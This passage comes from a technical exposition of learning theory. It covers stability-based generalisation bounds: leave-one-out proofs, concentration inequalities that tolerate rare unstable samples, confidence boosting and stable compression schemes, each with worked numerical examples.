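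Wu and Nichani give a less trivial example. The inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square. The label of x is f(x), where f is an unknown function whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. The procedure predicts that each input has the same label as the nearest training input, and the loss is the absolute error. The procedure is not uniformly stable, because all the training inputs might lie in one corner. Adding an example in the opposite corner would then change the loss there by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows.

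On a typical sample, the inputs are spread over the whole square. We divide the square into k² equal cells. If each cell contains at least one training input, the nearest training input to any test point is at most √2/k away. If we remove that input, a neighbouring cell still contains one within 2√2/k. Removing any one example therefore changes the loss at any test point by at most 2√2/k.

A given cell is empty with probability (1 − 1/k²)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n/k²). The union bound is now over the k² cells, so the number of training examples appears only inside the exponential, and increasing it lowers the bound. With n = 10,000 and k = 29, the probability that any of the 841 cells is empty is at most 0.6%. So on at least 99.4% of samples, no removal changes any loss by more than 0.098.

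That value of β is rather large. Using more cells would make β smaller but empty cells more likely, and the best compromise gives a β of order √(ln n/n). The argument also relies on noise-free labels and only two input dimensions. With inputs in a ten-dimensional cube, even two cells per side would give 1,024 cells, each far too wide for a useful bound. Wu and Nichani looked for more realistic applications and reported that finding them was "no easy feat".

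### The removed example behaves like a new one

A more widely useful approach relies on the removed example being independent of the trained model. Suppose a proof needs a quantity Xᵢ, computed from A(S⁻ⁱ) and zᵢ, to be small for every i. For instance, Xᵢ might be the error of the leave-one-out predictor on zᵢ. Since A(S⁻ⁱ) is trained without zᵢ, any concentration inequality for a fixed model and a new example applies to Xᵢ.

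The union bound applies even though X₁, …, Xₙ are not independent. It requires only that each Xᵢ exceed the chosen threshold with probability at most δ/n. The threshold must therefore be higher for all n examples than for one, by an amount that depends on how quickly the tail of Xᵢ decays.

The table gives the threshold in standard deviations of Xᵢ for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. We assume Xᵢ has mean zero. To cover all n examples, the union bound lowers the failure probability allowed for each one from 0.01 to 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001.

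| What we know about Xᵢ | Bound on the chance of exceeding t | Threshold for one example | Threshold for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian tail | 2 exp(−t²/2) | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Exponential tail | 2 exp(−t) | 5.3 | 14.5 |
| Fourth moment at most 3 | 3/t⁴ | 4.2 | 41.6 |
| Variance only | 1/t² | 10 | 1,000 |

With a Gaussian tail, requiring the bound to hold for all the examples raises the threshold only slightly, to √(2 ln(2n/δ)). For a sample of a million, it would be only 6.2. With only a bound on the variance, the threshold is √(n/δ), which grows in proportion to √n, usually too fast for the proof to work. For example, if a typical Xᵢ is of order 1/√n, the best bound we can give for the largest of them does not shrink as the sample grows.

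The logarithmic term is often necessary, since the largest of n independent Gaussian quantities is typically close to √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a problem in which this term determines the answer exactly. A d × d matrix must store n pairs, each made up of a random key and a random target. Looking up a key gives every target a score, and the lookup succeeds if the right target scores highest.

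The right score is about 1, and the wrong ones are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of √n/d. The largest wrong score is therefore about √(2n ln n)/d, which reaches 1 when d² = 2n ln n. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit for large n. If d² is above it by any fixed percentage, some matrix retrieves all n targets with high probability, and if d² is below it by any fixed percentage, no matrix does. Their matrix stores most of the pairs in the simplest way and uses a small reserve of coordinates to repair the few lookups that fail. A d² of order n is enough if the right target only has to rank within some fixed top fraction for all but a vanishing share of the keys.

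When the tails are heavy, one can sometimes bound a sum over the examples instead of each term. *Generalization Error Estimation for Primal–Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression* (2026) does this for an iterative regression method, assuming only that the noise has bounded variance. According to the paper, if we square the change in the fitted coefficients caused by removing each example and add up all n squares, the expected total is at most a constant C that depends on the number of training steps but not on n.

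The typical change is therefore at most about √(C/n), and on average no more than C/ε² examples cause a change larger than ε. But for a bound that holds for every example at once with probability at least 1 − δ, Markov's inequality gives only √(C/δ). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 times √(C/n), the same factor as in the last row of the table.

### Leaving an example out of every training step

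After controlling the leave-one-out predictors, a proof must still extend the result to A(S), the model that people actually use. If A(S) is close to A(S⁻ⁱ), whatever holds for A(S⁻ⁱ) at zᵢ nearly holds for A(S) too. When training proceeds in steps, researchers often make this comparison after every step. *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017) developed this method for gradient descent on three estimation problems, including phase retrieval.

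Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering an unknown vector x* with p entries from n measurements yⱼ = ⟨aⱼ, x*⟩², where the aⱼ are known vectors with independent Gaussian entries. We assume x* has Euclidean norm 1. Squaring hides the sign of each product, so the squared-error loss is not convex. Gradient descent starts from a reasonable first guess and produces estimates x¹, x², and so on.

The proof has to control every measurement because, even near x*, the curvature of the loss can be of order p, up to logarithms, if the error xᵗ − x* points in the direction of some aⱼ. Standard theory then allows only steps of order 1/p. But if every product ⟨aⱼ, xᵗ − x*⟩ is at most of order √ln p, the curvature is at most of order ln p, and gradient descent can safely take steps of order 1/ln p.

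Experiments had suggested that large steps were safe. With p between 20 and 1,000 and n = 10p, gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1 always reached a relative error of 10⁻⁵ within about 200 steps.

Because xᵗ depends on all the measurements, it is not independent of aⱼ. Without independence, the general bound on ⟨aⱼ, xᵗ − x*⟩ is the length of aⱼ times the length of the error, or about 32 times the length of the error when p = 1,000. The proof therefore uses n additional, hypothetical runs of gradient descent, where run l uses every measurement except the l-th.

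Let xᵗ⁽ˡ⁾ be the estimate of run l after t steps. Run l never uses a_l, so once we fix the other measurements, the product ⟨a_l, xᵗ⁽ˡ⁾ − x*⟩ is Gaussian, with standard deviation equal to the length of the error. For p = 1,000 and n = 10,000, we can use the table's threshold. After any given number of steps, except with probability 0.01, all 10,000 products are at most 5.4 times the length of the corresponding error, compared with about 32 times without independence.

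To cover all T steps as well, we need a union bound over nT events, each with failure probability at most δ/(nT). For 200 steps that is 2 million events, and the threshold rises from 5.4 to 6.3 standard deviations. For a million steps the threshold is 7.5. If we knew only the variance, the two thresholds would be about 14,000 and 1,000,000 standard deviations.

### Keeping the real run close to the imagined ones

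It remains to show that xᵗ stays close to each xᵗ⁽ˡ⁾. Let Dₜ be the distance between them after t steps. In the next step, both runs follow the gradients of the n − 1 measurements they share. Where the loss curves upwards in every direction, this shrinks the distance by some factor ρ < 1. The real run also follows the gradient of measurement l, which adds at most some amount c. Hence

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ ρDₜ + c.

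If the distance starts below c/(1 − ρ), it stays below that level however long training continues. The amount c is small because measurement l has a moderate loss at xᵗ⁽ˡ⁾, which again follows from independence.

This reasoning looks circular, because the distance shrinks only while the real run stays where the curvature is moderate, and that is what the proof is trying to establish. Induction over the steps resolves this. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) sets out such an induction for a model that estimates a merit score for each of n items. Each step carries forward four facts:

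1. The estimate as a whole is close to the truth.
2. For each item, the run that leaves it out is accurate on that item's score.
3. The real run is close to each of the leave-one-out runs.
4. The real run is therefore accurate on every score, which keeps it in the region where the next step also works.

Randomness enters the proof only through the concentration inequalities. If all nT events they describe hold, the rest of the induction follows by algebra. The proof therefore fails with probability at most nTη, where η is here the failure probability for one example at one step. In the merit-score model, gradient descent needs only about ln n steps, so the union bound over steps weakens the result very little compared with the union bound over items.

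For phase retrieval, the final theorem has a failure probability of order n/p⁵, which is about 10⁻¹¹ when p = 1,000 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (2018) later extended the method to runs that start from a random guess. Its proof also uses an imagined run that leaves out even less information, only one random sign from each measurement.

### A worked case with 10³⁰ steps

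*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) uses the method to analyse incomplete tables of data. For example, each row might be a language model, each column a question, and each entry might record whether the model answered correctly. Every row i has an unknown list of factors Xᵢ, and every column j has a list Yⱼ and an intercept ζⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is a logistic function of ζⱼ + ⟨Xᵢ, Yⱼ⟩. Only a random fraction of the entries is available. Let d be the larger of the numbers of rows and columns.

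Here the proof leaves out whole rows and columns. For each row i, Huang and Gu consider a hypothetical run whose objective replaces the observed terms of that row with their expected value. The run still estimates factors for row i, but its results don't depend on the noise in that row or on which of the row's entries are missing. With one such run for each row and each column, there are at most 2d runs.

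Let Eᵢ be the noise in the observed entries of row i, let Y be the column factors that the real run estimates, and let Y⁽ⁱ⁾ be those from the run without row i. (The factors are determined only up to a rotation, so we assume that the two sets have been aligned.) The error in row i depends on the product EᵢY, in which the two parts are dependent. Huang and Gu's proof splits it:

EᵢY = EᵢY⁽ⁱ⁾ + Eᵢ(Y − Y⁽ⁱ⁾).

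The noise in row i is independent of Y⁽ⁱ⁾, so a concentration inequality gives a sharp bound on the first term. The second term is at most the length of Eᵢ times the size of Y − Y⁽ⁱ⁾. This crude bound is good enough because the two runs differ in only one row, which makes Y − Y⁽ⁱ⁾ small.

The hypothetical runs have to begin with the first calculation on the data. Huang and Gu's procedure finds a rough estimate from a matrix decomposition, refines it one side at a time, and then runs gradient descent. All these stages use row i, so the proof follows a separate version of each stage for every row and column. An alternative would be to use a fresh part of the data for each stage, which would provide real independence but leave less data for each estimate.

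Huang and Gu's conditions limit gradient descent to fewer than about d¹⁰ steps. With up to 2d imagined runs, the union bound may have to cover about 2d¹¹ events. Each event must fail with probability of order at most d⁻⁽ᶜ⁺¹¹⁾, where c is a constant, to keep the final result's failure probability to order at most d⁻ᶜ.

For d = 1,000 and c = 2, the union bound covers 2 × 10³³ events, so a total failure probability of 10⁻⁶ leaves 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for each. With Gaussian tails, this raises the threshold from 5.4 to 13.5 standard deviations. This factor of about 2.5 stays nearly the same for any large d, because ln(d¹³) is 6.5 times ln(d²), and the theorem absorbs it into an unspecified constant. The tails are light enough for the proof to cover 10³⁰ steps of gradient descent, far more than anyone would run.

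Cui and Xu (2026), in *Convexity in Disguise*, study a wider class of problems in which gradient descent estimates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones. Their conditions on the loss have to hold only near the truth, so they too must show that the estimates stay there throughout training. They also explain why the errors shrink although the loss is not convex. Rotating both factors in the same way leaves their product unchanged, so the loss is flat in those directions. Cui and Xu rotate each estimate to match the truth as closely as possible, then add a penalty whose gradient is zero at the rotated estimate. The penalty therefore doesn't alter the steps of gradient descent, but it makes the objective strongly convex near the truth.

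The leave-one-out proofs described so far assume that removing one example, row or column changes only a small, separate part of the objective. This assumption fails for the associative memory of Barnfield and colleagues, because each stored target also competes with the right answer in every other lookup. Removing one pair therefore changes about n terms of the training loss. Barnfield and colleagues had to track all these changes together, and found that their combined effect on the trained matrix has, to leading order, the same form as the effect of removing a single term.

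## Proofs that tolerate rare unstable samples

Suppose we have shown, by a union bound or from a common cause, that all n examples are stable at once except on a set of bad samples with total probability p. The bounded-differences inequality still doesn't apply, because it allows no exceptions. Nor can we accept p as a failure probability and apply the inequality to the good samples alone, because the inequality needs independent examples, and the examples are no longer independent once we know that the sample is good.

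Let F be 1 if most of 10,000 fair coin flips are heads, 0 if most are tails, and 1/2 if there is a tie. If we call the ties bad samples, the probability p of a bad sample is about 0.008. Two good samples that differ in one flip always have the same majority, so F has zero sensitivity on the good samples. But F is 0 on about half of all samples and 1 on about half, so we can't apply the bounded-differences inequality to the good samples alone, because it would imply that F is constant.

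Conditioning on a good sample makes the flips dependent. If the first 9,999 flips contain 5,000 heads, the last one must be heads, since tails would make a tie. The proof of the bounded-differences inequality compares two possible values of one input and assumes that the later inputs have the same distribution in both cases. Conditioning breaks this assumption, so one flip can change the expected value of F given the flips so far by much more than it changes F itself.

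In this example, F differs from its mean by 1/2 on more than 99% of samples, although p is below 1%. A theorem that assumes only small changes between neighbouring good samples must therefore include a term for the exceptions that is larger than p by a factor of at least order √n.

### Kutin's inequality and Warnke's refinement

Let F be some quantity between 0 and M that we compute from the sample, such as the training error. Suppose that on every good sample, replacing any one example changes F by at most c, whatever the new example is. Kutin proved in 2002, in the form that Wu and Nichani give, that

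P[|F − E[F]| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(8nc²)) + 2nMp/c.

The first term resembles the ordinary bounded-differences inequality, but the deviation t is four times as large for the same probability. The second term accounts for bad samples and doesn't get smaller as t grows.

A factor of nM/c can arise when a proof reveals the examples one at a time and tracks the conditional expectation of F and the conditional probability that the complete sample will be bad. This probability starts at p and has mean p at every step. While it is below c/M, a single example changes the conditional expectation of F by at most about 2c, with c from the good samples and c/M times M from the bad ones. By Markov's inequality, the conditional probability exceeds c/M at a given step with probability at most pM/c. By the union bound, it exceeds c/M at any of the n steps with probability at most nMp/c.

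Warnke (2012), in *On the method of typical bounded differences*, lets the user choose the threshold. For any number a between 0 and 1, there is an exceptional event with probability at most np/a, and

P[F − E[F] ≥ t outside this event] ≤ exp(−t²/(2n(c + aM)²)).

Setting a = c/M gives the same exponent as Kutin's inequality and an extra term for bad samples of nMp/c, half of Kutin's. A larger a reduces the extra term but increases the sensitivity in the exponent. With a = 10c/M, for example, the extra term falls by a factor of ten and the deviation grows by a factor of 5.5.

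Warnke wrote for combinatorics, where such exceptions are often extremely rare. Consider a random graph with 1,000 vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 0.1, and let F be the number of triangles. Adding an edge creates one triangle for each common neighbour of its two ends, of which there are typically about 10 but could be 998. Warnke's good event is that no pair has more than about twice the typical number of common neighbours. In large graphs of this kind, the probability that this event fails is exponentially small in a power of the number of vertices, so it stays very small when multiplied by a polynomial factor. At edge probabilities of order m^(−1/3) for m vertices, the ordinary inequality gives only trivial estimates, whereas Warnke's gives nontrivial estimates almost down to m^(−2/3).

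In some problems it is easier to bound the change when both the old and the new sample are good. Warnke's inequality has a version for this case, but its error term is divided by the smallest probability of any single input value. The resulting error is tolerable for coin flips, but the bound is useless for continuous data because that probability is zero.

### Training stability

Kutin and Niyogi used Kutin's inequality to prove a generalisation bound for procedures that are not uniformly stable. Their condition, training stability, has two parts, and each must hold with probability at least 1 − η for every position i:

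- Swapping a new example into the sample changes the loss at that example by at most γ.
- Replacing an example changes the average loss on the n − 1 examples that both samples share by at most γ.

The first part bounds the expected gap by γ + ηM through the exchange identity. The second keeps the training error from changing much. The population risk must also be stable, which Kutin and Niyogi prove by applying Markov's inequality to the test points. A sample is bad if more than a fraction a of new examples would violate the first part when swapped into position i. The probability of a bad sample is at most η/a. To compare A(S) with A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) at a test point z, they compare both with the model trained with z in position i. Unless one of the two samples is bad, the risk changes by at most 2γ + 2aM. Choosing a = 1/n makes this bound 2γ + 2M/n, except with probability at most 2nη.

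If γ = λ/n and η = e^(−Kn) for constants λ and K, the theorem states that

P[|R(S) − R̂(S)| > t] ≤ 4 exp(−t²n/(1440(λ + M)²))

for all sufficiently large n and for t between order 1/n and some constant. With λ = M = 1, the limit on the gap at a failure probability of 0.05 is about 0.16 for a million examples, roughly 40 times the limit under uniform stability. For 10,000 examples it is vacuous.

Requiring η to be exponentially small is a more serious restriction than the constants. Some simple procedures satisfy it. One chooses the classifier with the fewest training errors from a finite list, provided that a single classifier on the list has the lowest risk. Another learns a finite set of strings by returning exactly the positive strings it has seen. If every string in the set has probability at least r, the chance of missing one falls roughly like (1 − r)ⁿ.

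For classifiers that fit every training label, however, η equals the expected risk when γ = 0. A new example is always classified correctly once it is in the sample, so swapping it in changes the loss on it exactly when A(S) misclassifies it. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee only if the expected risk is exponentially small.

The threshold learner from the previous section, which places its boundary between the largest negative and the smallest positive input, does not meet this requirement. For uniform inputs its expected risk is about 1/(2n), which is 0.00005 for 10,000 examples. Kutin and Niyogi state that in noise-free problems every learner that fits the labels using a class of finite VC dimension has an exponentially small η. The threshold learner is a counterexample, because thresholds have VC dimension 1.

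### Combes's extension

Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, found a way to pay for the bad samples only once. The idea is to ignore the values of F on the bad samples and replace them with values that make the function stable everywhere. This requires a stronger condition on the good samples. For any two good samples X and Y, however many examples they differ in, F must satisfy

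|F(X) − F(Y)| ≤ c × (number of positions where X and Y differ).

Let m be the mean of F over the good samples alone. Then, for t ≥ pnc,

P[F − m ≥ t] ≤ p + exp(−2(t − pnc)²/(nc²)).

The proof defines a new function F̄. Its value at any sample S is the smallest value, over all good samples Y, of F(Y) plus c times the number of positions where S and Y differ. (If there is no smallest value, the proof uses the greatest lower bound.)

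1. On a good sample, F̄ equals F. Choosing Y = S shows that F̄(S) is at most F(S), and the condition on pairs shows that no other Y gives a smaller value.
2. Replacing one example changes F̄ by at most c on every sample, good or bad, because it changes the number of differing positions by at most one for each Y.
3. The mean of F̄ is at most m + pnc. On good samples F̄ has the same values as F, and on bad ones it is at most m + nc, since some good sample has a value of at most about m and no sample differs from it in more than n positions.
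4. The ordinary bounded-differences inequality applies to F̄, whose inputs are still independent. F and F̄ differ only on bad samples, which adds p to the failure probability.

The maximum change M does not appear in the result, and F may even be unbounded on the bad samples. Kutin's and Warnke's inequalities become uninformative as M grows, even if F stays the same on the good samples.

However, the result is about the mean over the good samples, which may be far from the ordinary mean. Combes gives the example of a function equal to 2ⁿ when n fair coins all land on 0 and zero otherwise. Its ordinary mean is 1 for every n, but with 20 coins it is zero on all but about one in a million samples. Proofs of generalisation bounds usually bound the ordinary mean, so they also need to bound the difference between the two means. If F has values in an interval of length L, this difference is at most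 pL.

The condition on pairs is often harder to check. Checking single replacements is enough if any two good samples can be connected by replacing the examples that differ, one at a time, without passing through a bad sample. This is impossible in the coin example. A sample with 4,999 heads can differ from one with 5,001 in only two flips, and every path between them goes through a tie. F changes by 1 over these two flips, so c must be at least 1/2 and Combes's bound is vacuous. Warnke's and Kutin's bounds require checking only one replacement at a time, so they need a larger penalty for bad samples.

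When the condition holds, the exceptions weaken the bound only slightly. Suppose the gap satisfies it with c = 2γ + M/n, where M = 1, n = 10,000, γ = 1/n and p = 0.001. Then the gap is at most about 0.042, except on an event of probability 0.051. Under uniform stability, the corresponding bound is 0.037, with failure probability 0.05. In a 2024 revision, Combes extended the inequality to general metric spaces.

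### How rare the exceptions must be

The table compares the three inequalities for n = 10,000, M = 1 and c = 1/n. This value of c is the sensitivity of the training error when the model does not change. The third and fourth columns give the largest p and η that keep the term for bad samples at or below 0.01. The fourth assumes that p comes from a union bound over the examples, so p = nη. The last column gives the deviation in either direction at which the exponential term is also 0.01.

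| Inequality | Charge for bad samples | Largest p | Largest η | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutin | 2nMp/c | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.065 |
| Warnke, with a = c/M | nMp/c | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.065 |
| Combes | p | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.026 |

Without exceptions, the deviation would be 0.016. For Combes's inequality to give a total failure probability of 0.01, both p and the exponential part would have to be somewhat smaller than in the table.

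Whether the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ matters depends on why the exceptions are rare. If an example is unstable only when a mean-zero Gaussian quantity exceeds a threshold in absolute value, the threshold has to rise from 4.9 to 7.8 standard deviations, which many proofs can tolerate. If we know only that the fourth moment is at most 3, the threshold has to rise from 42 to about 4,900. For the threshold learner, η is fixed at about 0.00005, which is too large for any of the three inequalities, and the union bound alone gives 0.5.

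### Counting the unstable examples

We can also allow some examples to be unstable and bound how many there are. If each position is unstable with probability at most η, the expected fraction of unstable positions is at most η. By Markov's inequality, the fraction exceeds η/δ with probability at most δ, for any sample size n.

If "unstable" means that leaving out zᵢ changes the loss at zᵢ by more than β, then with probability at least 1 − δ

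|R̂(S) − R̂ₗₒₒ(S)| ≤ β + ηM/δ.

The union bound in the first section is vacuous for 50,000 examples and η = 0.0001. Even so, with probability at least 0.99, at most 1% of the examples are unstable, and together they change the average loss by at most 0.01M.

This approach does not control individual examples, and its error term includes 1/δ, so the same calculation is vacuous at δ = 10⁻⁶. It also relates the training error only to the leave-one-out error, which on rare samples may be far from the risk, as Kearns and Ron showed with their majority predictor.

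Bounds on higher moments could in principle replace 1/δ with a logarithm. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules*, measure stability by the q-th moment of the change in loss, (E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)|^q)^(1/q). The expectation is over both the sample and the test point, so samples need not be classified as good or bad. If these moments grow slowly enough with q, the leave-one-out error is close to the risk except with exponentially small probability. A similar result for the training error also requires controlling the change in loss at the removed example. The theorem gave the first exponential bounds for the leave-one-out error of ridge regression with unbounded labels, which is not uniformly stable.

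The method works less well for classification, where rare changes span the full range of the loss. If the loss changes by M with probability η and otherwise not at all, the q-th moment is Mη^(1/q). A proof by moments with failure probability δ needs q of about ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 at δ = 0.01. With η = 0.0001, the average change is 0.0001M, but the q-th moment is 0.135M. To reduce that moment to 0.0001M, η would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

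Wu and Nichani run into the same difficulty. They adapt the moment proof of Bousquet and colleagues to samples with exceptions, so as to allow a stability γ of order 1/√n, for which Kutin's inequality gives nothing useful. To keep the examples independent, they never condition on the good set. Instead, they apply Markov's inequality whenever the proof averages over some of the examples. If a change is too large with overall probability p, then except with probability √p it is too large for at most a fraction √p of the values being averaged. Each such step replaces p with its square root. The final error term contains

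p^(1/(16 ln(1/δ)))·M·ln n·ln(1/δ),

up to a constant. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the first factor falls to 1/√n only when p is about 10⁻¹⁴⁷. That is possible if p is exponentially small in n, but not if it is a power of 1/n.

### When rare examples cause the large changes

Sometimes an unusual example causes a large change, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. In regression, one label with an enormous error may move the fitted line a long way. If labels are unbounded, this change is too, and the ordinary inequality does not apply.

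Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, assumes that replacing zᵢ with zᵢ′ changes F by at most some distance d(zᵢ, zᵢ′). The distance may be arbitrarily large, but for two random examples its tails must be no heavier than Gaussian ones. With a random sign in front, d(zᵢ, zᵢ′) must satisfy the same bound on its exponential moments as a Gaussian with mean zero and some standard deviation Δ. The smallest such Δ is the sub-Gaussian diameter, and

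P[|F − E[F]| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2nΔ²)).

For example, let F be the average of n = 10,000 Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The distance is |zᵢ − zᵢ′|/n, which has no maximum, but Δ is √2/n. At a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is 0.038, about twice the true value of 0.020. Kontorovich used the inequality to prove apparently the first stability bound for unbounded losses. *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities* (Maurer and Pontil, 2021) extended the method to distances with exponential tails.

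This approach allows unusual examples but not unusual samples, because the limit d(zᵢ, zᵢ′) must hold for every choice of the other n − 1 examples. For the procedure that picks the better of two fixed classifiers, near-ties with a probability of only about 10⁻²² force the distance to be large even between ordinary examples.

In *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables*, Li and Liu (2024) call the conditions of Kutin and Combes too restrictive in practice and point out that Warnke's result still concerns bounded changes. They prove inequalities for much heavier tails, including those with only a finite number of moments. But they too take the worst case over the other examples, which they describe as a major weakness of their approach.

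Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, develop the case of finite moments into generalisation bounds. If replacing zᵢ changes F by at most H(zᵢ, zᵢ′), and H has a finite q-th moment for some q ≥ 2, then

P[|F − E[F]| > t] ≤ C₁·n·E[H^q]/t^q + 2 exp(−C₂t²/(n·E[H²])),

where C₁ and C₂ depend only on q. The two terms correspond to two ways in which F can end up far from its mean. Many ordinary changes may add up, which has a Gaussian tail, or one huge change may be enough by itself. With n examples, the probability that some H exceeds t is at most n·E[H^q]/t^q, by the union bound and Markov's inequality. In simulations, Lei and colleagues observed the transition from one kind of tail to the other, so the polynomial term is not merely a weakness of the proof.

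The polynomial term loosens the bound less than the 1/δ in Chebyshev's inequality does, because a single example has to produce the whole deviation. Suppose H is of order 1/n with four finite moments, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Ignoring constants, the polynomial term allows a deviation of n^(−3/4)·δ^(−1/4), or 0.03, and the Gaussian term allows 0.04, while Chebyshev's inequality would give 10. Including the constants makes the bound much weaker. For q = 4, C₂ is about 0.001, so even at δ = 0.01 the Gaussian term allows a deviation of about 0.7 when the second moment of H is 1/n².

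To prove a generalisation bound, Lei and colleagues assume that replacing zᵢ changes the loss at any test point by at most γH(zᵢ, zᵢ′), where the typical size of H stays constant as n grows. They also assume a moment condition on how much the loss of one model varies between test points. These assumptions allow the loss to be unbounded, but γ must shrink faster than 1/√n, and faster still if δ also shrinks, because the bound contains δ^(−1/q). Under uniform stability with a bounded loss, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's result only requires γ ln(1/δ) to be small.

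### Training several times and choosing

Another approach is to change the procedure through confidence boosting, which Schapire introduced in 1990. Markov's inequality is weak at small failure probabilities but adequate at 1/2, so we can train several models and hope that at least one is good.

Suppose we have 10,000 examples and a procedure whose expected risk after training on 1,000 is 0.02. We hold back 2,000 examples and divide the rest into eight parts of 1,000. A model trained on one part has a risk above 0.04 with probability at most 1/2. The parts are independent, so all eight models exceed 0.04 with probability at most 1/256. We then pick a model by its error on the held-out examples, which requires a union bound over only eight models. About ten more models would make the failure probability a thousand times smaller.

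The drawback is that each model is trained on only part of the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that boosting the one-inclusion graph algorithm gives a risk of order (d/n)·ln(1/δ), where d is the VC dimension. The optimal bound adds the logarithm to d instead of multiplying the two. In the earlier example with d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, boosting gives about 0.014, ignoring constants. This is far better than Markov's inequality alone but about six times the optimal bound.

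Boosting also needs a quantity that is never negative. In noisy problems, where one compares a model with the best in some class, the excess risk can be negative if the procedure may return a model from outside the class, so Markov's inequality does not apply. Aden-Ali and colleagues mention a regression method that has a sharp bound on its expected excess risk but does badly with constant probability.

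For randomised training, one can keep the data and change only the random seed. Yuan and Li (2023), in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, require the root mean square change in loss, averaged over the seeds, to be at most γ for every sample, replacement and test point. A few seeds may react strongly to a replaced example. In stochastic gradient descent, which follows the gradient of one randomly chosen example at a time, this can happen when a seed selects the changed example unusually often. Under this condition, Yuan and Li prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the absolute gap averaged over seeds is at most of order

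γ ln n·ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

To get a guarantee for one particular model, they set aside a fraction μ of the examples for validation and train K models on the rest, each with a different seed. They pick the model whose validation error is closest to its training error. K must be at least 2 ln(2/δ), so 11 runs are enough for δ = 0.01. The bound has the same order as before, except that γ now refers to the smaller training sample and the second term becomes M√(ln(K/δ)/(μ(1 − μ)n)). With 1% of the data used for validation, the μ(1 − μ) in the denominator multiplies this term by about 10.

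This rule selects for a small gap rather than accuracy, so it would prefer a model with 40% error on both sets to one with 0% training error and 5% validation error. Yuan and Li therefore also bound the excess risk of the usual rule, which chooses the model with the lowest validation error. Because the validation examples were not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the risk of every candidate without any assumption about stability. The stability theorem adds a reason to expect that at least one candidate has a small gap. It does not allow for rare unstable samples, because its condition must hold for every dataset.

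### Stable compression schemes

The maximum-margin classifier fails all the conditions that require every example to be stable with high probability, because removing a support vector nearly always moves its boundary. Yet it has a sharp high-probability bound. The proof bounds the number of unstable examples in every sample, without using the probability that any particular example is unstable.

A compression scheme selects at most k examples from the sample and builds its classifier from these alone. It is stable if we can delete any of the other examples and retrain without changing the classifier. The maximum-margin classifier on d input features is a stable compression scheme of size k = d + 1. It may have more than d + 1 support vectors, but some d + 1 of them are enough to determine the boundary.

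Littlestone and Warmuth's 1986 bound applies to any compression scheme that fits all the training labels, and it does not need stability. For any fixed k positions in the sample, the classifier built from the examples there is independent of the other n − k examples. If its risk is above ε, it classifies all of those correctly with probability at most e^(−ε(n−k)). The scheme may select any k positions, so a union bound over all the choices shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most of order (k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ))/n.

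*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) showed that stable schemes do not need the factor ln(n/k). With stability, the union bound can cover far fewer choices:

1. Divide the sample into 2k blocks of equal size. The k selected examples lie in at most k of the blocks, so some set of k blocks contains them all.
2. Delete the other k blocks. By stability, training on the remaining half of the sample gives the same classifier.
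3. For a fixed choice of k blocks, the classifier trained on them is independent of the other n/2 examples. If its risk is above ε, it classifies all of those correctly with probability at most e^(−εn/2).
4. There are fewer than 4ᵏ ways to choose k of the 2k blocks. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(S) ≤ (2/n)(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

The union bound covers sets of blocks instead of sets of examples, and the number of these sets does not depend on n. With 10 features, k = 11, so for n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the risk is at most 0.0058, compared with 0.0098 from the bound that does not use stability. For separating two classes by a hyperplane, no method can guarantee a risk of lower order than (d + ln(1/δ))/n. The 1974 leave-one-out bound on the expected risk of this classifier had order d/n, but no one proved a high-probability bound with the same dependence on d and n until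 2020.

These results rely on exact stability, so they do not cover a scheme whose classifier changes even slightly when we delete an unselected example. They also assume that the classifier makes no training errors. If it makes some, we can use Hoeffding's inequality in step 3 to compare its risk with its error on the deleted half. The error term is then √((k ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/n), which is 0.054 in the same example. But noisy data also tend to increase k. A support vector machine that tolerates errors keeps every example on the wrong side of its margin as a support vector, and with 1,000 support vectors among 10,000 examples, the error term is 0.37.

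Many features also make d + 1 large, and kernels can make it infinite. In *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020) used the same kind of stability to derive bounds that adapt to the data. One bound depends on the margin between the classes instead of the number of features, and it removes a logarithmic factor from earlier bounds of this type. A support vector machine with infinitely many features can therefore still have a sharp guarantee if a wide margin separates its two classes.

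## What can be proved for neural networks

Training a neural network takes many small steps on a loss that is not convex in the weights. Many sets of weights may fit the data equally well, so a stability proof can't simply compare two minima, as the proof for support vector machines does. The proof has to track the training steps or assume something about where they end.

### Two runs that differ in one example

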